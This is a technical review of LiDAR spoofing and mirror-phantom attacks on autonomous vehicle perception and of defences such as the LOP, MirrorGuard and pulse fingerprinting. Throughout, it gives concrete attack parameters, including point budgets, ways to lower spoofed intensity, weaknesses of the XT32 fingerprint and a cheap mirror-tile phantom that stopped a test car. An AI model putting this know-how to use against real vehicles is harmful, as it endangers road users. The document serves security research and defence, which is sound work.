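If an attacker records a real car at 7 metres and replays every return with perfect timing on the same rays of the same model of LiDAR, the forged car has the right number of points for its depth and the right spacing between them. The Chamfer distance between the forged car and the original is zero, and each pillar contains the same arrangement of points in both.

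No local classifier can use geometry to tell such a copy from the original, because the geometric inputs are identical. Only the intensity could differ among the seven numbers the LOP receives for each point. On a rotating sensor, the attacker can also turn the copy to another direction at the same depth, because the vertical angles and the horizontal step stay the same.

In the earlier worked example, the VLP-16 records about 450 points from the rear of a car at 7 metres. A spoofer that can overwrite 6,500 points has 14 times as many as it needs to fake that car, which takes up only about 15° of the 83° the spoofer can reach. Each false return replaces the real one behind it, so rays no longer appear to pass through the fake car, and the road behind it disappears from the scan. This also removes the evidence that CARLO and Shadow-Catcher use.

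Sato and colleagues draw the same conclusion about CARLO, SVF and Shadow-Catcher, which all assume that a spoofer cannot produce enough points with enough precision. The LOP's tests also depend on this assumption. A limit of 200 points is out of date for the VLP-16.

This argument still rests on what the equipment can do, because Sato and colleagues did not run any of these defences on their injected clouds. It does not require an exotic attack, however, since one of the four attacks in *PLA-LiDAR*, "record-based creating", forges an object from recorded points.

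### What the timing errors give away

The replayed car differs slightly from the original, and the two timing errors affect different tests. At 7 metres, neighbouring points on the same scan line are about 2.4 centimetres apart. On a real body panel, their depths differ by a few centimetres at most, mainly because of sensor noise. If each forged point has an independent depth error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, the depth difference between neighbours has a standard deviation of about 14 centimetres. A flat panel would then look like a rough layer about 20 to 40 centimetres thick.

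An error of 10 centimetres would barely change the one-way Chamfer distance. It adds at most about 0.01 square metres to the average, which could easily be less than the difference between two models of car. A test that compares each point with its neighbours along the scan line would be much more sensitive. On the VLP-16, a strip 1 metre wide contains about 250 points at this distance, plenty to estimate roughness. The LOP could learn such a feature from the coordinates, but its published tests don't include forgeries with this measured error.

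A defence should not rely on spoofed points staying rough. The roughness comes from limits in the spoofer's electronics, and an attacker with better timing could reduce it.

The 35-centimetre error leaves the local shape intact because it moves all the points together. At 7 metres, it changes the expected number of points by only about 10%. The error is more useful to a defence that compares scans, because the car's position would change between successive scans by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 50 centimetres. At ten scans per second, a supposedly parked car would seem to jump back and forth at around 18 km/h.

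### Intensity as a remaining trace

A spoofed copy with perfect geometry may still be too bright. The spoofing laser shines directly into the sensor and has to be stronger than the real echo, whereas a car scatters most of the light away from it. *Intensity-Aware Chosen Pattern Injection LiDAR Spoofing Attack* (Sako, Sato et al., 2024) reports that spoofed points on a VLP-16 often reach intensities of 250 to 255, the top of the sensor's scale. Ordinary surfaces such as cars and people usually measure between 0 and 100.

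Sato and colleagues used this difference to count their own spoofed points. Indoors, they treated every point with an intensity above 80 as spoofed, and estimate that their counting method missed about 4%. A defence could use a similar threshold if it allowed for number plates and reflectors, which send light straight back and can look very bright on a real car.

Sako and colleagues tried to remove the high-intensity trace by widening the attack beam, which weakened the light reaching the sensor. They also adjusted the depth of the false points, because the VLP-16 corrects intensity for distance. Together, the two changes lowered the intensity to about 60 to 75, within the normal range.

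Both adjustments have drawbacks. An attacker who uses depth to control brightness has less freedom to choose where the forged car stands, and a weaker pulse is less likely to overpower the real echo. When Sato and colleagues lowered their laser's voltage from 80 to 40 volts in an attack that erases points, the number of points they could remove fell steadily. Sako and colleagues do not report how many points they could still control at the lower power.

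To estimate how intensity affects detection, they changed the intensity of a real car's points in one nuScenes scan and left the positions alone. The detector SECOND gave the car a confidence of 0.48 at its original intensity of 4, 0.42 at 75, and 0.17 at 255. Saturated points can therefore make an attack fail even without a defence, and dimmer points restore most of the detector's confidence.

These scores come from an edited recording, not an injected car. One scan is also little evidence, and at the threshold of 0.5 that Xiao and colleagues used for PointPillars, even the unaltered car would have gone unreported. The value of 75 does not match the original reading of 4, and all the edited points had the same value, whereas the paint, glass and tyres of a real car reflect differently. The LOP takes intensity as an input and might detect this, but its threat model allows the attacker to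 choose any intensity, so its tests do not show how much these intensity differences would help.

### Sensors that block a chosen pattern

Of the nine LiDARs that Sato and colleagues studied, only the VLP-16 allowed chosen-pattern injection. The other eight had one of three features that prevented it, though the manufacturers don't appear to have added any of these features mainly for security.

| Sensor | Main obstacle to a chosen pattern | Points injected |
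|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 |
| VLP-32c | Fires 2 lasers at once | 9,711 |
| VLS-128 | Fires 8 lasers at once | No count given |
| Livox Horizon | Timing randomisation | 19,182 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 3,203 |
| Intel L515 | Timing randomisation | 321 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Timing randomisation | 28 |
| Leddar Pixell | Timing randomisation | No count given |
| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 113 |

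The OS1-32 uses light of 865 nanometres, but the researchers could only obtain sufficiently powerful lasers at 905 nanometres, so the sensor's low count is weak evidence about randomisation.

Simultaneous firing limits the shapes an attacker can forge because the false beam is wider than the sensor. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* explains that an outside laser cannot target one receiver, so all the receivers listening at that moment record the same false signal. On the VLP-32c, spoofed points appear in pairs at the same depth. The attacker can still forge an obstacle, but cannot reproduce a sloping rear window if the two points of a pair belong at different depths. A local test that uses the firing order could check for these matching depths.

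Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses so that the spoofer cannot predict when the next one will fire. An error of 10 nanoseconds moves the false point by 1.5 metres. In simulations with the five sensors' levels of randomisation, the average success rate of spoofing against detectors trained on KITTI fell to between 16% and 34%.

That protection depended heavily on the detector's training data. A version of PointPillars trained on nuScenes still detected the forged car in every case, while the version used in Apollo detected it in 10% of cases on average. The nuScenes version could identify a car from as few as 10 randomly chosen points, so destroying the shape made little difference.

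The simulations may also overstate the protection. The standard deviation of the Helios's pulse interval was about 5 nanoseconds, which corresponds to 0.75 metres of range, but the simulation used 1.5 metres. The values for the other four sensors are also about twice as large as they should be. Real errors could still be larger than the corrected values if the spoofer has to predict several pulses ahead.

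A local shape test should do well against these scattered forgeries. When the Horizon's randomisation is simulated, the points of a spoofed car spread over 90 metres of depth. If the pattern contains 2,000 points, about 90 of them fall inside a box 4 metres long, and they fill its interior instead of forming a thin shell. A detector that accepts such a cloud needs a separate check, which the sensor's randomisation already prevents the attacker from passing.

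Randomisation does not stop an attacker from erasing real objects, because the attacker does not need to produce a particular shape to do so. Sato and colleagues flooded sensors with about a million pulses per second, which moved the real points to random depths. In an outdoor test, Apollo's detector failed to detect five cars for more than 10 seconds.

### Spoofing a vehicle at speed

The measurements of chosen pattern injection used a stationary sensor no more than 10 metres from the spoofer. On a road, the spoofer has to keep its beam on a small moving target. At 100 metres, an aiming error of 1° puts the beam about 1.7 metres off target. In earlier physical tests, the target moved at no more than 5 km/h.

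Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a roadside system that could aim from 110 metres away at a car driving at 60 km/h. An infrared camera finds the LiDAR by the light it emits, a motor turns the spoofer towards it, and two lasers cover a wider area than one. A curved mirror collects enough of the LiDAR's light to synchronise the spoofer with it. The system's off-the-shelf parts cost about $2,300, and the laboratory equipment that drove it cost another $11,400. The researchers expect that much cheaper electronics could replace that equipment's most expensive component.

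They tested injection on a VLP-32c by creating a "ghost wall" at a fixed place on the road. The first three columns below give their averages at 60 km/h. The last column gives the angle a 1.8-metre-wide car would cover at the middle of each range.

| Distance from vehicle to wall | Injected points | Width of wall | Width of a car |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 410 | 4.7° | 20.4° |
| 10–20 m | 676 | 6.6° | 6.9° |
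| 20–30 m | 1,016 | 10.4° | 4.1° |
| 30–40 m | 897 | 10.2° | 2.9° |
| 40–50 m | 623 | 8.1° | 2.3° |
| 50–60 m | 248 | 3.1° | 1.9° |

In the road test, the spoofed wall was wider than a car beyond 20 metres, but the same angle would cover only about 40 centimetres at 5 metres. It was therefore too narrow to form a complete car at 5 to 10 metres, where Xiao and colleagues expect the forged car to appear. A forged obstacle at 20 to 30 metres can still be dangerous, since the researchers give the braking distance at 60 km/h as 20 metres.

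The wall was also less dense than the laboratory patterns. It contained about 80 to 100 points per degree, whereas the earlier measurements on the same sensor model imply that about 160 were possible. The wall did not fill the sensor's full height, which may explain some of the gap. The paper does not report how accurately the points formed a flat surface.

In a separate test, a vehicle running the open-source driving system Autoware approached a ghost wall at 15 km/h and stopped until the attack ended. Its software grouped neighbouring points into obstacles without having to recognise them as a car, so the ghost wall needed no realistic local shape. The test shows that injected points can stop a real vehicle, but not that they can pass a test like the LOP.

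A stationary car is harder to fake when the LiDAR is moving. At 60 km/h, the LiDAR travels about 1.7 metres between scans. A fake car 20 metres away in one scan must appear 18.3 metres away in the next, with about 19% more points, as a real car would. The attacker therefore needs recordings or a computer model of the car at many distances, and must continuously estimate the vehicle's position.

D-SLAMSpoof, Nagata and colleagues' attack on localisation, shows that a spoofer can change a pattern over time. It injects flat walls or corners and moves them repeatedly towards and away from the sensor. In simulation, the attack worked best when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second, with the localisation software set to match points up to 1 metre apart.

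Nagata and colleagues also ran the attack indoors against a VLP-16 mounted on a small mobile platform, and it disrupted three localisation programs in nearly all trials. Large moving surfaces are enough to disrupt localisation, so the result does not show that the spoofer could reproduce the details of an approaching car. The researchers expect the attack to be less effective on sensors with timing randomisation or pulse fingerprinting.

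### Stronger pulse fingerprints

Pulse fingerprinting lets a LiDAR recognise its own pulses. The XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and appears to accept an echo only if the interval between them is right. Random spoofing at a million pulses per second matched this interval in 2.1% of measurements, so a forged car of 2,000 points would keep about 42.

Sato and colleagues assumed a somewhat more successful attacker and kept 100 random points of the car. This lowered the attack's average success rate by only 3%, because detectors can still detect cars from sparse points. The density test would work better here, since the missing points leave gaps all over the surface.

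The fingerprint is also fairly simple. In the road-test study, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues found that the XT32's interval varies between 250 and 450 nanoseconds. They erased 96% of the points in the attacked area by firing pulses every 42 nanoseconds, which suggests that the sensor accepts errors of roughly that size. If so, a spoofer that always used the same interval could match about a fifth of the measurements, so a car that should have 2,000 points would have only around 400. Neither study tried this form of injection.

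A more complex fingerprint could use more pulses, but eye-safety rules limit the total power. With N pulses, each can have only 1/N of the power, which reduces the range by a factor of about √N. With two pulses, the range is about 71% of the single-pulse range.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, describe a sensor chip that keeps two pulses and also varies their relative strength. The design accepts an echo only if both conditions hold:

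|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |q′ − q| ≤ ε

Here Δt is the interval between the two pulses the sensor sent, q is the ratio of their strengths, and primes mark the received values. The constants τ and ε set the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so a real echo keeps the same ratio.

In an indoor test with a pedestrian at 40 metres, the method preserved 73% of the point cloud during an erasing attack that otherwise removed all of it. The chip did not yet authenticate pulses in real time, so the researchers scanned the scene twice at different laser strengths and applied the check to the recordings afterwards. They did not test chosen pattern injection, so the 73% figure does not measure protection against forged cars.

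A relay remains a problem for any fingerprint, because it returns the sensor's own pulse pair with the correct interval and possibly the correct ratio. But on a scanning LiDAR, the relay receives pulses only while the sensor points towards it, which confines the false points to a narrow strip behind the relay. A mirror isn't limited to a narrow strip and needs no injected light.

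## Forgeries made of genuine returns: mirrors and shaped objects

A laser spoofer has to imitate a surface point by point, but a mirror reflects the LiDAR's beam onto a real surface, such as the side of a parked car. Only the direction of each return is wrong, so a mirror phantom is the hardest case for a test of local shape. A specially shaped object produces returns whose direction is also correct, and the only error is in the detector's bounding box.

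### Where a phantom appears

Suppose a beam leaves the sensor in direction b, hits a flat mirror at x and continues to a point q on a real object. The echo returns along the same path. With the sensor at the origin, the measured depth is half of the whole folded path:

r = ‖x‖ + ‖q − x‖

The sensor assumes a straight path and places the point at p = r b. A flat mirror reflects light at equal angles, so p is the mirror image of q. If m is any point on the mirror and n is a unit vector perpendicular to its surface, then

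p = q − 2((q − m) · n) n

The term (q − m) · n is the distance from q to the mirror's plane. The formula moves q straight through the plane to the same distance on the other side.

Suppose a mirror stands 6 metres straight ahead, turned 45° so that it deflects the beam to the left, and a parked car stands 4 metres to the left of the mirror. In (forward, left) coordinates, m = (6, 0), q = (6, 4) and n = (−1, 1)/√2. The folded path gives r = 6 + 4 = 10 metres. The formula gives the same result, since (q − m) · n = 4/√2 and p = (6, 4) − (−4, 4) = (10, 0). The phantom appears in the vehicle's lane, 10 metres ahead, although the real car is 7.2 metres away and off to the side.

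A flat mirror does not change the angles between neighbouring beams. The reflected beams sample the parked car as a second sensor would from 10 metres away, and the phantom appears 10 metres from the real sensor. On the KITTI-like sensor, the phantom's points lie 3.5 centimetres apart horizontally and 7 centimetres apart vertically. A real car at that depth would have the same spacing, so a spacing test cannot tell the two apart.

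The phantom may still be incomplete, because the mirror's size limits how much of the reflected object the sensor sees. A board 0.9 metres wide and 0.6 metres high, turned by 45° at 6 metres, reveals a patch of about 1.1 by 1.0 metres at 10 metres. That patch returns about 435 points, or 39% of the 1,110 expected from a whole car rear, so the phantom looks much like a partly hidden real car. To show the whole rear, the attacker would need a board of roughly 1.5 by 0.9 metres.

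A mirror also avoids two problems of laser spoofing. The position of a parked car's image depends only on where the car and the mirror are, so the phantom stays in place as the vehicle approaches, and its point count rises as a real car's would. The mirror also blocks the beams that would have reached the road behind it, so they cannot appear to pass through the phantom. The image swaps left and right, but this changes little because cars are nearly symmetrical.

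### Phantoms on the road

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues tried this attack on a Kia Soul with a 128-beam Ouster OS1 LiDAR on its roof. They fixed 30 by 30 centimetre mirror tiles to a board at the corner of a junction, for about $60 in total. According to Bouferroum and colleagues, the mirrors reflected the approaching car, so the phantom it detected was its own image.

The researchers used two, four or six tiles and turned the board to 30°, 45° or 60° from the sensor's forward axis. The vehicle approached from about 20 metres at 8 km/h. With two tiles, the detector CenterPoint reported an unknown object with low confidence. With four tiles, it reported a car with 65% confidence, and with six, its confidence rose to 74%.

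They then used six mirror tiles to test the attack with the driving software Autoware controlling the vehicle. In every successful attack, the planner stopped the vehicle for the phantom. At 30°, the phantom appeared only when the vehicle was within a few metres of the mirrors, so it stopped abruptly late in the turn. At 45° the vehicle stopped partway through the turn, and at 60° it stopped before the turn began. In the illustrated run at 60°, Autoware stopped even though it had labelled the phantom "unknown".

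These tests show that the attack can stop a real vehicle, but not how often it does, because Yahia and colleagues do not report how many runs failed. All the tests took place in dry weather at low speed.

The paper's fitted formulas warrant more caution. One predicts the phantom's sideways offset from tan 2θ, where θ is the board's angle, but tan 2θ is undefined at 45°, one of the angles tested. The exact mirror-image formula gives a finite offset there. The reported point counts also conflict. The paper gives a peak of 25 points for two tiles at 30°, while a later hand-labelled recording with the same settings contains 1,893 phantom points in 18 scans, an average of about 105 per scan.

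### Finding the mirror before the phantom

Bouferroum and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the attack, built MirrorGuard to remove phantom returns before the scan reaches any detector. Because a phantom's shape does not distinguish it from a real object, MirrorGuard looks for the mirror first.

The method fits a plane to the ground, removes the ground returns and groups the rest into clusters with DBSCAN. It then performs a principal component analysis on each cluster by computing the three eigenvalues of the points' covariance matrix, which are the variances along three perpendicular directions. On a flat board, two of these are large and the third is close to zero. The direction with the smallest variance is the surface normal, and the square root of that variance measures the cluster's thickness.

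MirrorGuard treats a cluster as a possible board if it has at least 80 returns, is less than 12 centimetres thick, leans no more than about 17° from upright and stands 2 to 18 metres away. Vans and walls can also meet these conditions, so MirrorGuard compares the cluster's median reflectivity with that of other returns at similar range. The threshold is a ratio of 3, and the real mirror boards were 4.4 to 13.4 times as bright as their surroundings.

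MirrorGuard next searches for structures that the sensor appears to see through the board. For a return at p, the beam crosses the board's plane at the point λp, where

λ = (m · n) / (p · n)

The crossing point must lie within the board's outline, and λ must be between 0 and 1, so that the board stands between the sensor and the apparent point. In the example above, λ is 0.6, so the beam crosses the plane at 6 metres and the phantom lies 4 metres behind it. A real mirror board is opaque, so no direct return can come from behind it. At least half of a structure's returns must pass this test and lie no more than 19 metres behind the board.

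Measurement errors blur the edges of a board, so MirrorGuard also checks how dark the structure is. The light that produces a phantom reflects off the mirror twice, so if the mirror reflects a share ρ of the light each time, the echo has only ρ² of the strength it would have without the mirror. In the real recordings, phantoms had 0.14 to 0.17 times the reflectivity of the background at the same range.

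The double reflection probably explains only a small part of the darkness. A mirror that reflects 90% of the light would leave 81% after two reflections. Most of the darkness must come from the reflected surface, the angle of the beam or the sensor's calibration, which the researchers combine in a separate correction term. The darkness test therefore has less basis in physics than the opacity test and depends more on how these particular phantoms looked.

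MirrorGuard tracks each suspicious structure across scans and normally confirms it only after four observations, provided that it is very dark or has a high enough score. The score rises with the number of observations, the size of the structure and its overlap with the board, and falls with distance and brightness. Two further alarms cover small or sparse structures. MirrorGuard sets the main alarm's thresholds from the first 60 scans of a drive, without labels or training.

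After confirmation, MirrorGuard extends the removal to neighbouring dark returns and fills short gaps in detection. It restores some returns if they fall outside the board's outline. To allow time for these steps, it delays returns from suspicious directions, which made up 4.9% of a scan on average in the real recordings. In closed-loop tests, the delayed returns reached the driving software 0.73 seconds after the scan, and all others after 0.13 seconds. A vehicle at 20 km/h covers 4.1 metres in 0.73 seconds.

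In this method, local geometry identifies the mirror, while the phantom gives itself away by its position relative to the mirror. Removing parts of MirrorGuard shows how much this relation contributes on the real recordings:

| Version of MirrorGuard | Phantom returns removed | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts every structure seen through a possible board | 96.8% | 58.4% |
| The same, with the opacity test | 97.2% | 90.6% |
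| Complete, but without any darkness test | 89.2% | 97.8% |
| Complete | 96.3% | 98.3% |

MirrorGuard can find almost all phantom returns just by checking whether they lie behind a board, but over two-fifths of the returns it removes using this check alone are not phantoms. The opacity test corrects most of these errors. Darkness mainly helps MirrorGuard find the rest of a phantom once it has found part of it.

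### Results on real and simulated drives

The nine real recordings come from experiments by Yahia and colleagues, one for each combination of board size and angle. Bouferroum and colleagues labelled individual returns by hand and scored MirrorGuard on 224 scans containing 21,837 returns from the phantom vehicle. MirrorGuard removed 96.31% of these returns at a precision of 98.30%, where precision is the share of removed returns that came from any reflection, including reflected background. In each recording, it began removing returns no later than one scan after the first labelled phantom scan.

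MirrorGuard wrongly removed 483 of 22.9 million other returns. Most of the 22.9 million were far from any mirror, so the error rate behind the detected boards is more informative. There, it wrongly removed 48 of 33,906 returns, or 0.14%. On two public recordings of city driving without an attack, it removed none of 64,006 returns at object height in the vehicle's path.

Processing a scan took 59 milliseconds on average on a server processor without a graphics card, and 98.9% of scans were processed within the 100 milliseconds between scans.

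All nine attacked recordings use the same site, sensor and vehicle, which limits how far the result generalises. The researchers also used the characteristics of this attack to set the bounds of one alarm. Without that alarm and the one for sparse structures, MirrorGuard still removed 94.1% of the phantom returns, so the main result does not depend on either alarm.

Five existing neural networks and other classifiers were trained on the labelled recordings for comparison with MirrorGuard. The best, LMNet, removed 98.38% of phantom returns at 97.22% precision. When the training data left out the board angle used in the test, LMNet removed 50.0% of phantom returns from the 30° and 60° recordings, while MirrorGuard removed 96.6%.

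In 18 simulated drives at 8 km/h, MirrorGuard removed 98.65% of phantom returns at 98.88% precision, counting only scans with at least 100 returns from the phantom. The phantom was the vehicle's own reflection in some drives and a parked car's in others. On a simulated straight road, MirrorGuard worked equally well at 20 and 30 km/h. At 35 km/h it missed the phantom in one of five drives at 45° and one of five at 60°, because the phantom appeared in only three scans.

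The researchers also had Autoware drive in the CARLA simulator. Its planner stopped for the phantom in all 20 attacks without MirrorGuard and in none of the 20 with it. In a separate test, a following car hit the Autoware vehicle in all five attacks without the defence and in none of the five with it. The episodes at each angle differ only in when the software started, so they cover only two road situations.

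MirrorGuard covers an attack only if the board is large enough to appear flat in the scan and bright against its surroundings, and the phantom lies within a limited depth behind the board and remains in view over consecutive scans. It does not cover mirrors that hide real objects, curved or moving mirrors, or the effects of weather and lighting. Light that bounces off two mirrors would require a different model. MirrorGuard has not been tested specifically on glass façades or wet roads.

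### Why the earlier checks miss phantoms

Bouferroum and colleagues reconstructed the main tests of CARLO, ADoPT and Shadow-Catcher and applied them to 191 phantoms in the real recordings. With a box drawn tightly around the points, CARLO flagged none, and neither did ADoPT. At one setting, Shadow-Catcher flagged 68.1% of the phantoms, but also 100% of simulated real vehicles at similar ranges. CARLO's thresholds came from published graphs, and ADoPT received ideal motion estimates. The results still agree with the geometry, since the board blocks the beams behind the phantom and the phantom moves consistently between scans.

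Flagging unusually bright returns works against some laser spoofers, but the phantom returns here are usually dimmer than the others. A randomly chosen phantom return is brighter than a randomly chosen other return only about 13% of the time.

No published test has applied the LOP to these phantoms. Its intensity input might help, although dark paint also returns little light. More fundamentally, the LOP would rarely have had a car box to reject, because CenterPoint detected the phantom as a car in only 13 of 216 scans at a confidence threshold of 0.35.

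The vehicle can brake without such a box, as Autoware did for the laser-made ghost wall. In the three recordings with the largest board, grouping points into unclassified obstacles placed the phantom in the vehicle's path in 41 of 85 scans. After MirrorGuard filtered the points, this happened in only one scan. The 74% confidence in the original attack shows how convincing a phantom can be at its best, but a phantom can be dangerous at much lower confidence.

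### Objects that mislead the detector

A shaped object, such as the one in the Roadside attack, has a real surface with the right point density. The LOP often rejects the false car that the detector reports.

A test of local parts can help because the evidence against a car lies in the parts of the box that the object does not fill. On the KITTI-like sensor, a surface half a metre square at 7 metres returns about 210 points, so about nine-tenths of the rays that a car would stop continue to the road or other background.

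Deleting the box can still be the wrong correction. If a small object is in the lane, the vehicle may need to avoid it even though it isn't a car. If the object is beside the road, the useful correction is to shrink the box so that it no longer extends into the lane. A test that only accepts or rejects boxes can't relabel or shrink them.

An attacker can also fake a car with hardly any surface points. *Invisible but Detected* (Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues, 2025) describes Shadow Hack, which uses mirror sheets to remove returns from the ground. The gap resembles the shadow behind an object, and the detector reports an object that is not there. In physical tests at 10 metres, the attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases against PointPillars and 98% against a version of SECOND. A density test should flag this forgery if the reported box contains few points. Shadow-Catcher would have more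 difficulty, because the attack creates the shadow that it checks for.

Unusual local shape is a less dependable sign. According to a 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues on a real-time defence, early attackers optimised the geometry of special objects, often for 3D printing. Others later achieved similar effects by placing ordinary cardboard, drones or boxes at carefully chosen positions. A piece of cardboard has no odd surface to smooth away, and a defence that smooths irregular surfaces detected the hidden car in only 11.7% of scans with one of these ordinary-object attacks and 4.0% with another.

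### Recovering a hidden car from its surface

Most of the attacks in that review hide a real car instead of forging one, and the defence by Zhang and colleagues is designed for such attacks. It starts when the detector reports no vehicle at a cluster of points ahead. The cluster may contain a hidden car and objects the attacker placed around it. Cars vary much less in shape than these objects, which can take almost any form, so the defence estimates the car's surface and treats the remaining points as suspect.

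A neural network takes the mixed cluster and generates points on the car's likely surface, in a coarse version with 128 points and a detailed version with 512. The defence uses the coarse version for clusters of up to 256 points, because the detailed version can include false surface where the input is sparse. It then deletes each measured point whose squared distance to the nearest generated point exceeds 0.08, which corresponds to a distance of about 28 centimetres if the coordinates are in metres. The detector receives the cleaned scan.

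The researchers train the network with three penalties: one for misclassified points, one for the symmetric Chamfer distance between the generated and true surfaces, and one for errors in local curvature. For each point, they compute a covariance matrix from its neighbours and define the curvature as

κ = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)

where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue. Curvature is 0 on a flat panel and reaches 1/3 if the neighbours spread equally in all directions. MirrorGuard uses the same smallest eigenvalue to measure the thickness of a whole board, whereas here it describes the bend of a small patch.

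On KITTI, Zhang and colleagues tested four attacks at 10 to 50 metres, with 60 successfully attacked scans for each attack and distance range. The defence recovered the hidden car in 88.3% to 95.0% of these scans. Processing took less than 0.06 seconds per scan, including detection with the network PIXOR. An earlier defence that searched for the added objects took 2 to 3 seconds.

The method also worked against attacks missing from its training data. After training on two attacks, it recovered 86.7% to 91.7% of cars hidden by the other two. When the researchers trained it only with random clusters of points in place of adversarial objects, the rate was 71.6% to 90.0%. These results support their decision to model the car instead of the attack.

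In outdoor tests with a 32-beam sensor, the defence recovered a parked sedan in 86.7% to 93.3% of attacked scans. It recovered an SUV in 93.3% and a van in 80.0%, after the researchers had added examples of both to the training data. Each rate comes from only 30 scans, so the defence missed the van six times. On a small computer suited to vehicles, the defence and PIXOR together took 0.12 seconds per scan, slightly too long to keep up with a sensor that turns ten times a second. The defence and PointPillars took 0.09 seconds.

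A defence that reconstructs cars can also create one by mistake. In simulated street scenes, it caused the detector to report a non-existent car in 2.1% of scans with a bus shelter, 1.3% with a billboard, 1.1% with a traffic barricade and none with a traffic drum.

In its current form, the defence would not stop the Roadside attack, because that attack makes the detector report a car, so the cluster is not suspicious and the defence never starts. The surface model could perhaps be used to test reported cars instead, by predicting a car's whole visible surface and checking how much of it the measured points cover. A half-metre object would leave most of that surface uncovered, but so would a real car mostly hidden behind a van.

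## What happens when a real obstacle is rejected as a fake

A real car mostly hidden behind a van can look much like a spoofed one, so a defence that deletes suspicious detections will sometimes delete a real obstacle. Xiao and colleagues argue that this is tolerable because a distant car has little influence on the vehicle's next move, and the system can correct its mistake as the car gets closer.

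They also rely on the tracker, the software that links detections of a moving object across frames into a record called a track. In the common setup they cite, the tracker creates a track after an object is detected in 6 consecutive frames and drops it only after 60 frames without a match. A forged car can therefore gain a track much more easily than a real car can lose one. They estimate a less than 0.1% chance that the LOP misses a distant object in several consecutive frames, but do not show the calculation.

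### How long a tracker remembers

The figures of 6 and 60 frames come from camera systems. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* that a tracker should wait for 0.2 seconds of detections before creating a track and keep an unmatched track for 2 seconds, which is 6 and 60 frames at 30 frames per second. With a LiDAR that turns ten times a second, the tracker would need only 2 scans to create a track and would keep an unmatched one for 20.

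LiDAR trackers often drop undetected objects sooner. *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (Weng, Wang et al., 2019) describes a widely used baseline that drops a track after two missed scans. *Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2019), which introduced the Waymo Open Dataset, uses a baseline that gives each track a score of up to 3 and subtracts 0.3 for every miss, so even a track with the maximum score reaches zero after ten misses. The documentation for Autoware's *multi_object_tracker* lists a default lifetime of one second.

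| Tracker | Longest gap it tolerates |
|---|---|
| Camera rule cited by Xiao and colleagues | 2 seconds |
| Waymo baseline | About 1 second |
| Autoware default | 1 second |
| Weng and colleagues | 0.2 seconds |

Alongside their argument, Xiao and colleagues cite the tracker with the shortest memory as an example of tracking in general. Its memory is deliberately short. When Weng and colleagues extended it from two scans to three, missed cars on KITTI fell from 788 to 775, but false detections rose from 365 to 503.

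A long tracker memory also weakens the defence. If a tracker with a two-second memory is already tracking a forged car when the LOP starts to delete the car's boxes, the tracker can keep the car in its output for another two seconds.

### Errors that repeat from scan to scan

A tracker can keep following an object despite an isolated wrong rejection, but wrong rejections of the same object are likely to be repeated. For example, a parked car half hidden by a van returns nearly the same points in successive scans, and a classifier will usually give similar points similar scores.

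Suppose a defence rejects a real car in 10% of scans. If the errors were independent, the chance of three rejections in a row starting at a given scan would be 0.1³, or 0.1%. If each rejection instead raises the chance of another in the next scan to 90%, that chance is 0.1 × 0.9², or 8.1%. A run of 20 rejections, enough to outlast even the two-second memory, would then have a probability of about 1.4%, though it would practically never happen with independent errors.

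The tracker can't fill in rejected detections for an object that has no track yet. If a cyclist comes out from behind a lorry and the defence deletes the first detections, the rule that delays tracks for forged cars also delays the cyclist's track. If that rule requires three accepted detections in a row, and the defence rejects the cyclist in half of all scans at random, starting the track takes 14 scans on average. At 10 scans per second, a car at 50 km/h travels 19 metres in that time.

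In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The crash involved neither spoofing nor a defence against it, but it shows how much a lost track can matter. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated it in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). According to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, the software treated the pedestrian as a new object whenever it changed the pedestrian's classification, so it could not use the pedestrian's earlier path to predict the collision, and the car did not slow down.

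### Most rejections happen without an attack

Even a low error rate produces many wrong deletions, because a vehicle detects many real objects. With 20 real objects detected per scan and ten scans per second, a defence checks 720,000 real detections an hour. If it wrongly rejects 0.1% of them, it deletes 720 an hour, or one every five seconds.

Attacks are presumably rare. Suppose a vehicle meets one attack in 1,000 hours of driving, the forged car appears in 100 scans, and the defence removes it from 90 of them. In those 1,000 hours the defence also deletes 720,000 real detections, so only about one deletion in 8,000 removes a forgery.

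The harm depends on how the errors are grouped. A tracker can bridge nearly all of the 720 hourly errors if they fall on different objects in single scans. If they come in runs of 20, there are only 36 runs an hour, but each lasts two seconds, which is longer than most of the tracks in the table last.

The published error rates are mostly far above 0.1%. *Shadow-Catcher* flagged 6.9% of real objects as fake, which would mean about 2,500 false flags an hour with just one real object in range in every scan. At least 99.5% of the objects CARLO rejected were forged, but that share depends on how many forgeries the test contained and would be zero on a drive without an attack.

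To show with 95% confidence that a defence rejects fewer than 0.1% of real objects, researchers would need to test it on about 3,000 independent examples and find no errors. Repeated scans of the same parked car would not count as separate examples because they are not independent.

### Distance, occlusion and small objects

In their conference slides, Xiao and colleagues report that 12.95% of false positives lie within 10 metres and 16.53% within 20 metres, and comment that farther objects are harder to detect. These are cumulative shares of all false positives, so they do not show how likely the LOP is to reject a car at a given distance. The slides do not define "false positive". The paper's discussion suggests it means a real object that the LOP rejects, but its wording could also cover forged objects that the LOP accepts.

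If the first reading is right, 83.47% of the wrong rejections lie beyond 20 metres, which supports the argument that most errors are distant. But the nearest 10 metres contain 12.95% of the errors, 3.6 times the 3.58% found between 10 and 20 metres. The 10–20 metre band covers three times the area, so if real objects were spread evenly over both bands, the error rate would be about 11 times higher in the nearest one. Partly hidden cars, which resemble forged ones at short range, could explain this.

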